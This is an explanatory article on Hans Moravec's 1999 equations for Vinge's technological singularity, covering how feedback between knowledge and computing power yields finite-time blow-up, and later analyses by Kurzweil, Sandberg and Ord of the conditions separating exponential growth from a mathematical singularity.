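# Hans Moravec's "Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity" (1999)

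## What is Moravec's note, and what did Vinge mean by a singularity?

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) is a one-page mathematical note that the roboticist Hans Moravec posted on his Carnegie Mellon University web pages. It describes a feedback loop in which knowledge makes computers faster, and faster computers, once they do their own research, produce more knowledge. Moravec modeled the loop with a few short equations and found that in several versions computing power reaches infinity on a definite date.

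The title refers to Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematics professor and prize-winning science-fiction author. Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) credits him with introducing the idea of the technological singularity. Moravec came to the subject from robotics. According to his curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, he earned a Stanford doctorate in 1980 for a camera-equipped robot that took about five hours to get through an obstacle course, then directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon for 25 years. He also wrote two books about the future of machine intelligence, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1998).

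The note supplements Moravec's second book, *Robot*. On a web page titled *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT*, under chapter 1 ("Escape Velocity"), Moravec listed it with two other items on accelerating progress: a 1993 essay by Vinge and a 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea edited by the economist Robin Hanson. The note comments on Vinge's argument, which had no equations. Moravec files it under "informal reports" in his curriculum vitae.

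### Vinge's claim

Vinge first published the idea in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as hard to see through as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole (the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage). He made the argument more fully ten years later in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. Moravec also had a paper at that symposium, and he later hosted a copy of Vinge's essay on his own site.

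Vinge's 1993 argument starts from the forecast that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence. He named four ways this might happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks and their users could become so together, people could merge closely enough with their machines to count as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. The first three depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

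Vinge then argued that such an intelligence would drive much faster progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running what-ifs in their heads. Machines running the same kind of simulation at much higher speed would open a similar gap over us. Vinge held that people would then have to discard their old models of the future.

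Vinge did not claim the whole idea as his own. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had written of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than any human at designing machines designs an even better one. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" earlier, in a conversation about accelerating technology that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind and so missed the point, because "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, Vinge thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

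The closest he came to mathematics was a phrase, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

Vinge also explained how the runaway might fail to happen. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had accepted Moravec's estimate that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which could leave the machines of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware curves would start to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that further improvement required. Machines would be very powerful, but progress would end. Moravec's equations assume that machines can take over this research.

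By 1998 Vinge had a second way the singularity could fail to happen, this time because of software. In his replies to Hanson's commentators, he imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why no singularity had come. Their explanation was a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's law being the regular doubling of computer hardware), under which the best achievable effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what they can do. Vinge called this a scenario, not a principle he believed.

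### Faster progress, unpredictability and infinity

People have used "singularity" to mean at least three things: accelerating progress, a limit to prediction, and a literal infinity. Vinge meant the first two, with superhuman intelligence as their cause. He had several chances to say whether he also meant a literal infinity.

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) was Hanson's attempt to get the idea a proper hearing. He invited 34 people to comment, including Moravec, and thirteen did. Vinge replied to some of them, but not to Moravec. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that a simple resistive term will always stop a curve from going to infinity. Vinge agreed that his version of the singularity did not imply that anything becomes infinite. He repeated this to the writer Damien Broderick and explained the metaphor: in general relativity and mathematical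 modelling, a singularity is a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He conceded to Peter McCluskey that the word's greatest weakness was its suggestion of something going infinite, "which I certainly did not mean".

Vinge did defend the limit to prediction, though not always equally strongly. In the 1998 replies he reduced his thesis to two points, that superhuman intelligence is plausible within a fairly short time and that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also admitted that a more level-headed view of superhuman minds, close to Hanson's, seemed increasingly plausible to him. But in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) he returned to the stronger claim that events beyond the singularity would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

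Later usage only added to the confusion. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change
- self-improving technology
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation
- a crisis brought on by growing complexity
- the inflexion point at which growth begins to slow
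- infinite progress in a finite time

He found three main groupings: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He remarked that few people, if any, consider infinite progress plausible. The one possible exception he named was the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory concerns the final moments of a collapsing universe.

Sandberg classified what he called the "Vinge/Moravec model" under infinite progress, as well as under accelerating change and self-improving technology. The joint name is a little unfair to Vinge, whose essay, as Sandberg noted, describes no quantitative model. Moravec introduced the infinity. When he discussed the subject again in 2003 with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, Moravec remarked that Vinge had not suggested an actual infinity, and Kurzweil agreed.

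The equations still have some value despite these problems. Sandberg pointed out that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also produce infinities, which physicists treat as signs of where the theories stop applying. He complained that readers too often assume a technological singularity must be a mathematical one and then dismiss it as unphysical.

People still use the black-hole imagery. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying four months later that it was past the event horizon. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing returns. The metaphor therefore implies a point of no return, but not an infinite quantity.

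### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Moravec's note uses differential equations, which give a quantity's speed of change, usually in terms of its present size. The speed of change of a quantity *x* is written dx/dt. Solving the equation means finding a curve for the quantity's size over time that satisfies the equation at every moment.

Three growth rules are enough to follow most of what Moravec did. Under dx/dt = 1, the quantity *x* grows at a constant speed, like a tank filling from a tap. Under dx/dt = x, it grows in proportion to its size, like savings at compound interest, which is exponential growth. Under dx/dt = x², the speed is proportional to the square of the size, so doubling *x* quadruples the speed. This is called hyperbolic growth because the solution is a hyperbola. The table starts all three at *x* = 1, where their speeds are equal.

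| Time t | Constant speed: 1 + t | Exponential: e^t | Hyperbolic: 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 2 | 3 | 7.39 | none |

The exponential curve doubles every 0.69 units of time. It eventually passes any number, but it is finite on every date, and no date on it is special. The hyperbolic curve takes 0.5 units to double the first time, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on, halving each time. These intervals add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 1. That date is a finite-time singularity, and the rule doesn't define the curve beyond it. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on (at t = 0.1 they stand at 1.105 and 1.111).

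Strictly speaking, Vinge's "exponential runaway" never reaches infinity at any finite date. His other phrase, about successors arriving on a still-shorter time scale, leaves open whether there is such a date. If each interval is half the one before, the total is finite and the process has a final date. If the intervals run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit and there is no final date. Sandberg made the general point that whether the feedback Vinge described yields a finite-time singularity or just accelerating growth depends on the exact form of the equation, which is a good reason to write the equation down.

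The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already done this for world population in 1960, fitting a hyperbola to two thousand years of data. The paper, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's *Doomsday*, gave 13 November 2026 as the date on which the population would approach infinity. The precision was a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026—they got it all wrong*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fine print allowed an error of five and a half years either way. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's projections stayed relatively accurate until around 1993, although Sandberg puts the end of the fit at about 1970. People then had fewer children than the equation required, and the population was a little above eight billion on the predicted date.

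The equation was a decent description for decades before it failed, and nothing in it indicated what would make it fail. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) observes that hyperbolic growth has since returned as a hypothesis about software, in models where AI speeds up AI research. One such model is presented with the caveat that its infinity marks the point where the model breaks down and is not a prediction.

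### How the note came about

Moravec started with a formula from 1997, V = exp(V*t), and only later used a differential equation. The formula appears in his published correspondence with Vinge and Kurzweil, where V is computing power and exp(x) means e^x. In suitable units, ordinary Moore's-law growth is V = exp(t). Multiplying t by V in the exponent looks like a natural way to let faster computers speed up their own improvement.

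The model fails in an odd way, and Vinge's reply to it was amused. Solving for the time t at which computing power reaches a level V gives t = log(V)/V, using the natural logarithm. Computing power reaches 2 at t = 0.347 and 2.72 at t = 0.368, but the equation puts 4 back at t = 0.347 and 10 even earlier, at t = 0.230. Plotted against time, the curve rises until it becomes vertical at a computing power of about 2.72, then turns back toward earlier times as computing power continues to increase. The equation has no solution for times later than about 0.368.

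The 1997 formula wrongly applies today's computing power to all the time since the start, as if machines had always been this fast. A differential equation avoids this because it calculates each moment's progress from the computing power at that moment. Moravec dropped the formula on 15 February 1999. His note, dated that month, opens with equations that link computing power, V, to "world knowledge", W, his term for everything known that helps to build better computers.

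The date in the heading is right for only part of the note. Kurzweil responded to Moravec's equations, Moravec answered him on 10 March, and most of the second half of the note matches that answer. Moravec must have added it in March or later without changing the date. A triple row of dashes marks the join. Above it, he assumes that every addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and directly below it he calls that assumption "surely too optimistic".

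## How do the 1999 equations reach infinity in a finite time?

The note links world knowledge (W) to computing power (V) and adds a rule for how fast W grows. In the first half, Moravec kept the link fixed and changed only who does the research. He also shifted and scaled every quantity so that no constants appear. This keeps the algebra short, but converting the results to years takes some extra work.

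### The link between knowledge and computing power

The equation V = exp(W) relates computing power V to knowledge W. Adding a fixed amount to W multiplies V by a fixed factor. In these units, each extra 0.69 of knowledge (the natural logarithm of 2) doubles computing power.

Moravec thought of knowledge as a collection of independent innovations. A better sorting algorithm might get the same result with half the computation. RISC, a processor design based on simple instructions, might get twice the computation from the same number of gates (the basic switching circuits on a chip). CMOS, a type of circuit, might fit twice as many gates into the same space. A computer with all three would be eight times as powerful, because each innovation multiplies the effect of the others. A computer with ten such innovations would be 1,024 times as powerful.

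### Humans alone, then computers alone

In the first case, a constant number of people work at a steady pace without help from computers. Knowledge W then grows at a constant rate, dW/dt = 1, so W = t and computing power V = exp(t). V doubles every 0.69 units of time, as in an ordinary Moore's law.

In the second case computers do all the research, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed: dW/dt = V. Since V = exp(W), this is dW/dt = exp(W), which takes three steps to solve:

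1. Put everything involving W on one side: exp(-W) dW = dt.
2. Integrate both sides: -exp(-W) = t + C, where C is any constant.
3. Choose C = 0 and rearrange: exp(-W) = -t, so V = -1/t and W = log(-1/t).

The note has negative times because of how Moravec chose C. The equation determines how fast W grows from any given level but not when W reaches that level, so shifting the whole curve along the time axis gives another solution. Moravec put the infinity at t = 0, so t = -3 means three time units before the infinity. Converting t = 0 to a calendar date would require knowing how much computers contribute to research today.

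In this case, computing power follows the hyperbolic rule from the previous section, because dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V². It is 1/8 at t = -8, 1/4 at t = -4, 1/2 at t = -2 and 1 at t = -1. Each doubling takes half the time remaining before t = 0. Moravec observed that the curve rises very slowly at first and could pass for an exponential around t = -1, before its "glorious singularity".

Knowledge also becomes infinite at t = 0, but it grows far more slowly. One millionth of a time unit before then, V is a million and W is only 13.8. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that the solution to this kind of equation lags behind every hyperbola until the last moment and still reaches infinity in finite time.

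The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described a similar loop in 1985. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's short 1996 version, in which computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' own working time. Once machines are the researchers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months, so speed reaches infinity in four years. Moravec's second equation, with the same starting pace, reaches infinity in about 2.9 years because his computers speed up throughout each doubling, while Yudkowsky's speed up only at the end of it.

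### Humans and computers together

The computers-only equation describes the past badly. When V is 0.01, the next doubling takes 50 time units, against 0.69 for humans working alone, because nobody else is doing any research. In the third case, which Moravec considered the most realistic, humans keep working at their steady pace and growing computer power gradually overtakes them:

dW/dt = 1 + V

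The 1 is the human contribution and V is the computers' contribution, so the two are equal when V = 1. Substituting exp(W) for V and separating the variables gives dW/(1 + exp(W)) = dt. Multiplying the top and bottom of the left side by exp(-W) turns it into exp(-W) dW/(exp(-W) + 1), whose integral is -log(1 + exp(-W)). Setting this equal to t gives 1 + exp(-W) = exp(-t), and therefore

V = 1/(exp(-t) - 1)

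As t approaches 0, exp(-t) approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and V goes to infinity. The table compares this with the humans-only curve.

| Time t | Humans only: exp(t) | Humans and computers: V | Computers' share of research: V/(1 + V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 5.0% |
| -1 | 0.368 | 0.582 | 36.8% |
| -0.1 | 0.905 | 9.51 | 90.5% |
| -0.01 | 0.990 | 99.5 | 99.0% |

At t = -3, the computers have made almost no difference, but by t = -0.01 computing power is a hundred times what humans alone would have achieved. Most of that gap opened in the last tenth of a time unit.

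The second and fourth columns contain the same numbers because putting Moravec's solution into V/(1 + V) gives exactly exp(t). The computers' share of research therefore grows exponentially, at the same rate as computing power did when humans worked alone. Since humans never stop contributing, the share can reach 100% only when V is infinite, so the time left before the infinity is the time the share needs to grow to 100%.

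If computers have just caught up with humans, their share is 50%. One more doubling takes it to 100%, so the equations reach infinity in ln 2 time units, which is one doubling time of the human era. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a web page of material from his book *Robot*, Moravec wrote that computing power had doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s. If that was the pace of unaided humans, the equations reach infinity two years after computers catch up. From a 10% share it takes about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years, and from a 1% share about 13 years.

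The constants that Moravec removed make no difference to this result. With them restored, the link is V = b exp(aW) and the growth rule is dW/dt = h + cV, where h is the human contribution. Let m = cV/h be the computers' contribution as a multiple of the humans'. Then

dm/dt = ah × m(1 + m)

This is the original equation for V, except for the factor ah, which is the growth rate of computing power when humans work alone. The constants determine how long a human-era doubling takes but don't affect how many doublings remain.

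Moravec's note does not compare the equation with data, but his own figures allow a rough check. In *Power and Presence*, the doubling time for computing power falls to 18 months in the 1980s and to one year by the late 1990s. In the equation, growth speeds up only because computers take over more of the research. Starting from a two-year human pace, an 18-month doubling time would mean that computers already did about 19% of the research and that infinity was less than five years away. But the 18-month pace lasted for about a decade. Growth in computing power therefore accelerated much too slowly to fit the equation, and something other than computers taking over research must explain at least part of the acceleration.

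### Kurzweil's objection

Kurzweil objected to the link V = exp(W) because he thought doubling knowledge should only double computing power, so that V = W. Under V = exp(W), doubling knowledge squares computing power, so when W goes from 10 to 20, V goes from about 22,000 to about 485 million. With Kurzweil's link, the computers-only rule becomes dW/dt = W, which gives ordinary exponential growth, and adding a constant human contribution doesn't create a singularity.

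Moravec gave two reasons for moving away from the exponential link. New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, so innovations don't all multiply together. Searching a growing store of knowledge may also take more and more computation.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how innovations combine in AI software. It measured how much computation various improvements save when training small language models. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older network design, but the combined improvements gave 7.9-fold. This supports Moravec's first reason but doesn't refute the exponential link. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain is about two-thirds of the prediction. If every later batch of innovations lost the same third, the link would be roughly V = exp(0.67W),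 and rescaling W would remove the 0.67. The link would break only if innovations overlapped more as knowledge accumulated.

Kurzweil kept V proportional to W in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. But he called this a conservative assumption and accepted that independent innovations multiply one another's effects, with CMOS again among the examples. He also solved a version of Moravec's computers-only equation, dW/dt = C^W with C greater than 1, and found the singularity at t = 1/ln C. His remaining objection was that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. That is a good reason to expect the equation to fail eventually, but it doesn't establish how V depends on W before then.

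### Better computers, and more of them

Moravec tried weakening the link between W and V. The singularity remained with V = exp(√W) and even with V = exp(W^(1/4)), which is a weak link at first. At W = 100 it gives a computing power of only 24, compared with 100 under Kurzweil's V = W, and it doesn't overtake V = W for good until W is about 5,500. The singularity disappeared when Moravec weakened the link all the way to V = W.

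He then found a simple case that keeps Kurzweil's proportionality for each individual computer. Suppose the power of one computer grows in proportion to knowledge, and the number of computers grows the same way. The world's total computing power is the product of the two:

V = W²

When humans are still contributing, the equation is dW/dt = 1 + W². Separating the variables gives dW/(1 + W²) = dt, and integrating gives arctan(W) = t. So W = tan(t) and V = tan²(t). Here Moravec set t = 0 when knowledge is zero, so both W and V become infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

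The weaker link gives a much slower takeover. Computers match the human contribution when W = 1, at t = π/4, which is exactly halfway to the singularity. If they took 80 years from the start to match human researchers, infinity would come another 80 years later. Under V = exp(W), the wait was a single doubling time. Both links produce a singularity, but how urgent it seems depends heavily on which link is right.

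The change also has a drawback that Moravec didn't mention. When humans work alone at a steady pace, V = W² gives V = t², so each doubling takes longer than the last, whereas the original link gave Moore's law. For V to grow exponentially under V = W², human effort would have to grow exponentially too.

Moravec joked that the tangent "has lots of singularities" and that he liked the one at π/2. The tangent does go to infinity again at 3π/2, 5π/2 and so on, but these later singularities are meaningless as forecasts. Just after π/2 the tangent is an enormous negative number, so knowledge (W) would have to fall from plus infinity to minus infinity. This is impossible under the equation, because W grows at the rate 1 + W², which is always positive. A graph of computing power (V) doesn't show the problem, because V is the square of W and so is never negative. V seems to come back down from infinity,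 touch zero at t = π and start rising again.

Lecture notes from CSUN (California State University, Northridge) use this equation to show that a smooth differential equation can have a solution that ends at a finite time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Solutions that Blow Up* (2011) treats the pieces on either side of such a break as two separate solutions, because no continuous path connects them. V = -1/t likewise splits into two solutions at t = 0, and the later one gives negative computing power.

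### What the equations leave out

None of the equations contains an upper limit. Chalmers points out that the process can't continue indefinitely if energy is finite, although he thinks it could push speed and intelligence far beyond the human level. Ord compares this with exponential growth, which often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. A resistive term like Benford's can be negligible until late in the process.

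The equations also leave out costs. In the V = W² case, the number of computers rises with knowledge, but the model doesn't account for buying or powering them. The programmer Hal Finney raised a related objection in a mailing-list post, *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999). He expected diminishing returns and "friction" from coordinating ever more computers and people to keep knowledge from growing in proportion to total computing power. Sandberg summarises the work of a later critic, Hamacher, who objected that the model ignored competition and the allocation of resources.

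The most serious omission may be the delay between a discovery and its use. In all of Moravec's cases, a discovery immediately speeds up every computer. In the humans-and-computers case, with a human-era doubling time of two years, once computers contribute 100 times as much as humans, the next doubling of the world's computing power takes about five days, and the one after that takes less than three. But a new chip design has to be tested and manufactured before it can help with research. Ord considers it highly unlikely that the time for one round of improvement, which he calls the generation time, could shrink towards zero.

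The equations also assume that a computer twice as fast does twice as much research. Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion and argues that either could happen without the other. Ord makes a similar point about recent models that track the efficiency of AI. In these models, the amount of labour grows explosively, but the intelligence of each worker need not change. He notes that Moravec and Solomonoff had taken the same approach much earlier. An infinite V would supply unlimited research labour, but not necessarily the superhuman intelligence that Vinge had in mind.

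## What separates very fast growth from a finite-time singularity?

In 1999 Moravec found exponential growth when V = W and a singularity when V = W². The boundary had to lie between these two cases, where he would have expected tame behaviour. The equations there were hard to solve, so he ended his note by guessing that just before a singularity appears "you get non-computably rapid growth". Taken literally, that means growth too fast for any computer program to calculate.

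### Every power above 1

The guess was wrong. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced the 1999 equations, which he now found "more confusing", with equations for a single quantity x. If computers do all the research, x can stand for world knowledge, and the link V = W² becomes dx/dt = x². He wrote an exponent slightly above 1 as (n+1)/n, so that n = 1 means an exponent of 2 and n = 100 means 1.01:

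dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at t = 0

The mathematics program Maple gave him the solution

x = (n/(n − t))^n

The denominator reaches zero at t = n, so every exponent above 1 produces a singularity. With an exponent of 1.01, it occurs at t = 100. As n grows, the formula approaches e^t and the singularity moves further into the future without limit. Among powers of W, then, V = W is the largest that avoids a finite-time singularity.

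Early data can't show which side of the boundary a process is on. With n = 100, x is 2.73 at t = 1, compared with 2.72 for a pure exponential, and 169 at t = 5, compared with 148. If the first doubling takes two years, t = 5 is about 14 years after the start and the singularity is about 290 years after the start.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how much evidence an ideal observer would need to tell exponential growth from hyperbolic growth. In its model, improvements of equal size arrive at random, either at a constant average rate (exponential) or at a rate that rises with each improvement (hyperbolic). The observer knows both patterns exactly and has to choose between them with at most a 5% chance of error. With an exponent of 1.01 and improvements of 1% each, the observer needs roughly 1,500 improvements by the paper's formula, and x has grown more than two-million-fold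 by then. Stronger feedback reduces the number needed, but the answer can still come late. With an exponent of 1.39 and improvements that each double capability, the observer needs nine improvements, which on average leaves less than two months before the singularity, out of an expected 19.

### Adding up the time to infinity

There is a general test for any equation of the form dx/dt = f(x). At level x the quantity grows at speed f(x), so climbing a small further distance dx takes a time of dx/f(x). Adding up these times from the starting level x₀ gives the total time needed to reach infinity:

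T = ∫ dx/f(x), from x₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, x becomes infinite at time T; otherwise x stays finite on every date. The only other requirement for x to become infinite is that f(x) stays positive, so that x never stops growing. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Mathematicians call it Osgood's test, according to *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010).

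For dx/dt = x, starting at 1, the time needed to reach a level X is log(X), which grows without limit as X increases. For dx/dt = x², the time is 1 − 1/X, which never exceeds 1. With an exponent of 1.01, each doubling takes about 0.7% less time than the one before, which is enough to make the total time finite.

The test also explains why Moravec had such trouble getting rid of the singularity in 1999. Suppose computers do all the research and knowledge starts at W = 0. The time to infinity under each of his links is then:

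| Link | Time to infinity |
|---|---|
| V = exp(W) | 1 |
| V = exp(√W) | 2 |
| V = exp(W^(1/4)) | 24 |

To get these numbers, write the link as V = exp(W^(1/k)) and substitute u = W^(1/k). The integral becomes k times the integral of u^(k−1) exp(−u), which equals k × (k − 1)!, or k!. A singularity therefore still occurs however high the root, but it can be very far away. With the tenth root, it occurs after about 3.6 million time units, where one unit is the time knowledge would take to grow by 1 at its initial speed.

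Reaching any finite level takes a finite time, so whether the total time is finite depends only on how f behaves at ever higher levels, where faster growth can make up for an earlier slow stretch. Ord concludes that measuring returns to research over a limited range can't confirm or rule out a singularity without some assumption about the shape of f beyond that range.

### The gap between exponential and singular growth

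*Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) gives two shortcuts that avoid the integral. For a singularity, f(x)/x has to rise without limit, and it is sufficient for f(x) to keep up with some power of x above 1. Some functions pass the first test and fail the second. Moravec tried one of them:

dx/dt = x(1 + log x)

Let y = 1 + log x. The growth rate of x is then y. The derivative of y is also the growth rate of x, so dy/dt = y. Therefore y grows exponentially, and x = exp(e^t − 1). This double exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every time t.

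Squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back. Substituting y = 1 + log x turns dx/dt = x(1 + log x)² into dy/dt = y², so y grows hyperbolically and x = exp(t/(1 − t)) reaches infinity at t = 1. Any other power above 1 on that factor also produces a singularity, which occurs at t = n when the power is 1 + 1/n.

The next table compares the double exponential with an ordinary exponential and with Moravec's n = 100 curve.

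| Time t | Exponential: e^t | Exponent 1.01 (singularity at t = 100) | Double exponential: exp(e^t − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.73 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.54 | 595 |
| 5 | 148 | 169 | about 10^64 |
| 100 | about 10^43 | infinite | a number with about 10^43 digits |

The curve with the singularity grows far more slowly than the double exponential until the last instant before t = 100. It takes 6.7 time units to grow a thousandfold, while the double exponential takes 2.1. The blow-up condition classifies curves by their eventual behavior, so it is a poor guide to which one is more alarming in the near future.

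Moravec found that multiplying the growth rate by another factor, 1 + log(1 + log x), gives a triple exponential, and one more such factor gives a quadruple exponential. None of these has a singularity, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 creates one. He ended by asking what happens with infinitely many factors.

With Moravec's terms, the endless product is infinite for every x above 1, because the factors approach 1 too slowly. Plain logarithms give a better answer. The product is then x × log x × log(log x) and so on, stopping before the first logarithm that is below 1. With this product, x takes one time unit to climb from 1 to e, another to reach e^e (about 15), and a third to reach e^15.15 (about 3.8 million). After the fourth, it has about 1.7 million digits. There is no singularity, because growth passes through infinitely many such stages and each takes one unit. A program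 can calculate this growth too, so the 1999 guess fails.

### Kurzweil's case for the logarithm

Kurzweil thought that real growth belonged in this gap. In a 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge, quoted by Sandberg, he argued that a power above 1 was hard to justify theoretically, but that a logarithm could be justified. His example was the Internet, whose value to each user, he said, rises only with the logarithm of its size, so the total value of a network of n users is n log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n². If the growth rate of knowledge followed Metcalfe's formula, knowledge would reach a singularity in finite time, which would not happen under Kurzweil's.

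The step from the value of a network to the speed of research is an analogy. Ord offers a more direct version. If each AI researcher benefits slightly from the work of all the others, so that individual output rises with the logarithm of their number A, total progress is proportional to A log A. He adds that growth can easily become slower than exponential if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate each other's work. Replacing A with A^0.99, for example, eventually has this effect.

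Kurzweil also pointed to chess, where exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in playing strength. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy later supported this with a graph of computer chess ratings, which rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time.

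Ord objects that an Elo rating is already the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of winning. Every 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo is exponential improvement in the more basic measure. The chess record therefore can't establish that returns to computing are logarithmic without an argument for preferring the Elo scale.

Changing the scale from x to log x doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, because if one becomes infinite on some date, so does the other. The choice of scale does matter if one of the scales has a maximum. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system's reliability reaches 100%. That kind of infinity is physically possible and doesn't imply unlimited intelligence.

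A finite world would stop double exponential growth as well as growth toward a singularity. In the table above, the double exponential grows by a factor of 10^64 in five time units. Kurzweil's objection that a finite world can't contain infinite knowledge therefore gives no reason to prefer the double exponential.

In his 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil used the equation dW/dt = W + W ln W, which is Moravec's x(1 + log x) in different notation. He gave the solution as W = exp(e^t), but that is the solution to dW/dt = W ln W. The correct solution is exp(e^t − 1) when W starts at 1. The two curves differ only by a factor of e, so the error doesn't affect his conclusion.

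The appendix also derives double exponential growth without a logarithm. It assumes that each computer's power is proportional to knowledge, W, while the resources people devote to computing grow exponentially and independently of W. Sandberg asked why those resources shouldn't depend on knowledge too, since knowledge helps the economy grow. If they were proportional to W, the equation would become dW/dt = W², as in Moravec's case where better computers also become more numerous. Sandberg wrote that any such positive feedback would produce a singularity. That is slightly too strong, because resources that grew only as 1 + log W would again give Moravec's double exponential.

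### Improvement in rounds

These equations, like those in the 1999 paper, leave out the delay between a gain and its use in further research. Ord argues that this delay makes a singularity much harder to reach.

If dx/dt = x² and x starts at 1 when t = 0, x becomes infinite at t = 1. Suppose instead that improvement comes in rounds of one time unit, each adding x² to x. Then x runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This growth is double exponential, but x stays finite at every date. Larger gains per round wouldn't change this, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

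A singularity requires infinitely many generations of machines in a finite time, so the time each generation takes must shrink towards zero quickly enough for the sum to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. If the nth generation works n times as fast as the first, the generation times are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the total is infinite. If it works n² times as fast, they are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total is about 1.64 times the first generation's time.

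Once the generation times meet this condition, the size of each gain hardly matters. Gains may even shrink from round to round, provided that capability eventually passes every finite level. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. Capability grows enormously, but there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to capability, which does produce a singularity.

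A falling doubling time is therefore weak evidence of an approaching singularity. If gains per round keep increasing, the doubling time can approach zero while the generation time stays the same. Ord describes a capability measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continues, the measure grows faster than exponentially, roughly as exp(0.05t²) with t in months, but it is always finite.

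Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described a feedback loop that leads to a finite-time singularity. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that the halving time would fall to two years once machines doubled the effective size of the computer science community. His equations reached infinity in 4.62 years with heavy spending on machines and in 21.51 years with a hundredth of that spending. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but still thought that growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in a middle case lasting about 11 years.

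Ord simplifies the example to the same series of doublings as Yudkowsky's, which starts at two years and reaches infinity after four. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months:

| Year | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | none | 512 |
| 6 | none | 8,192 |

The floor makes no difference until three months before the infinity. After that, growth is exponential, at eight times the original pace.

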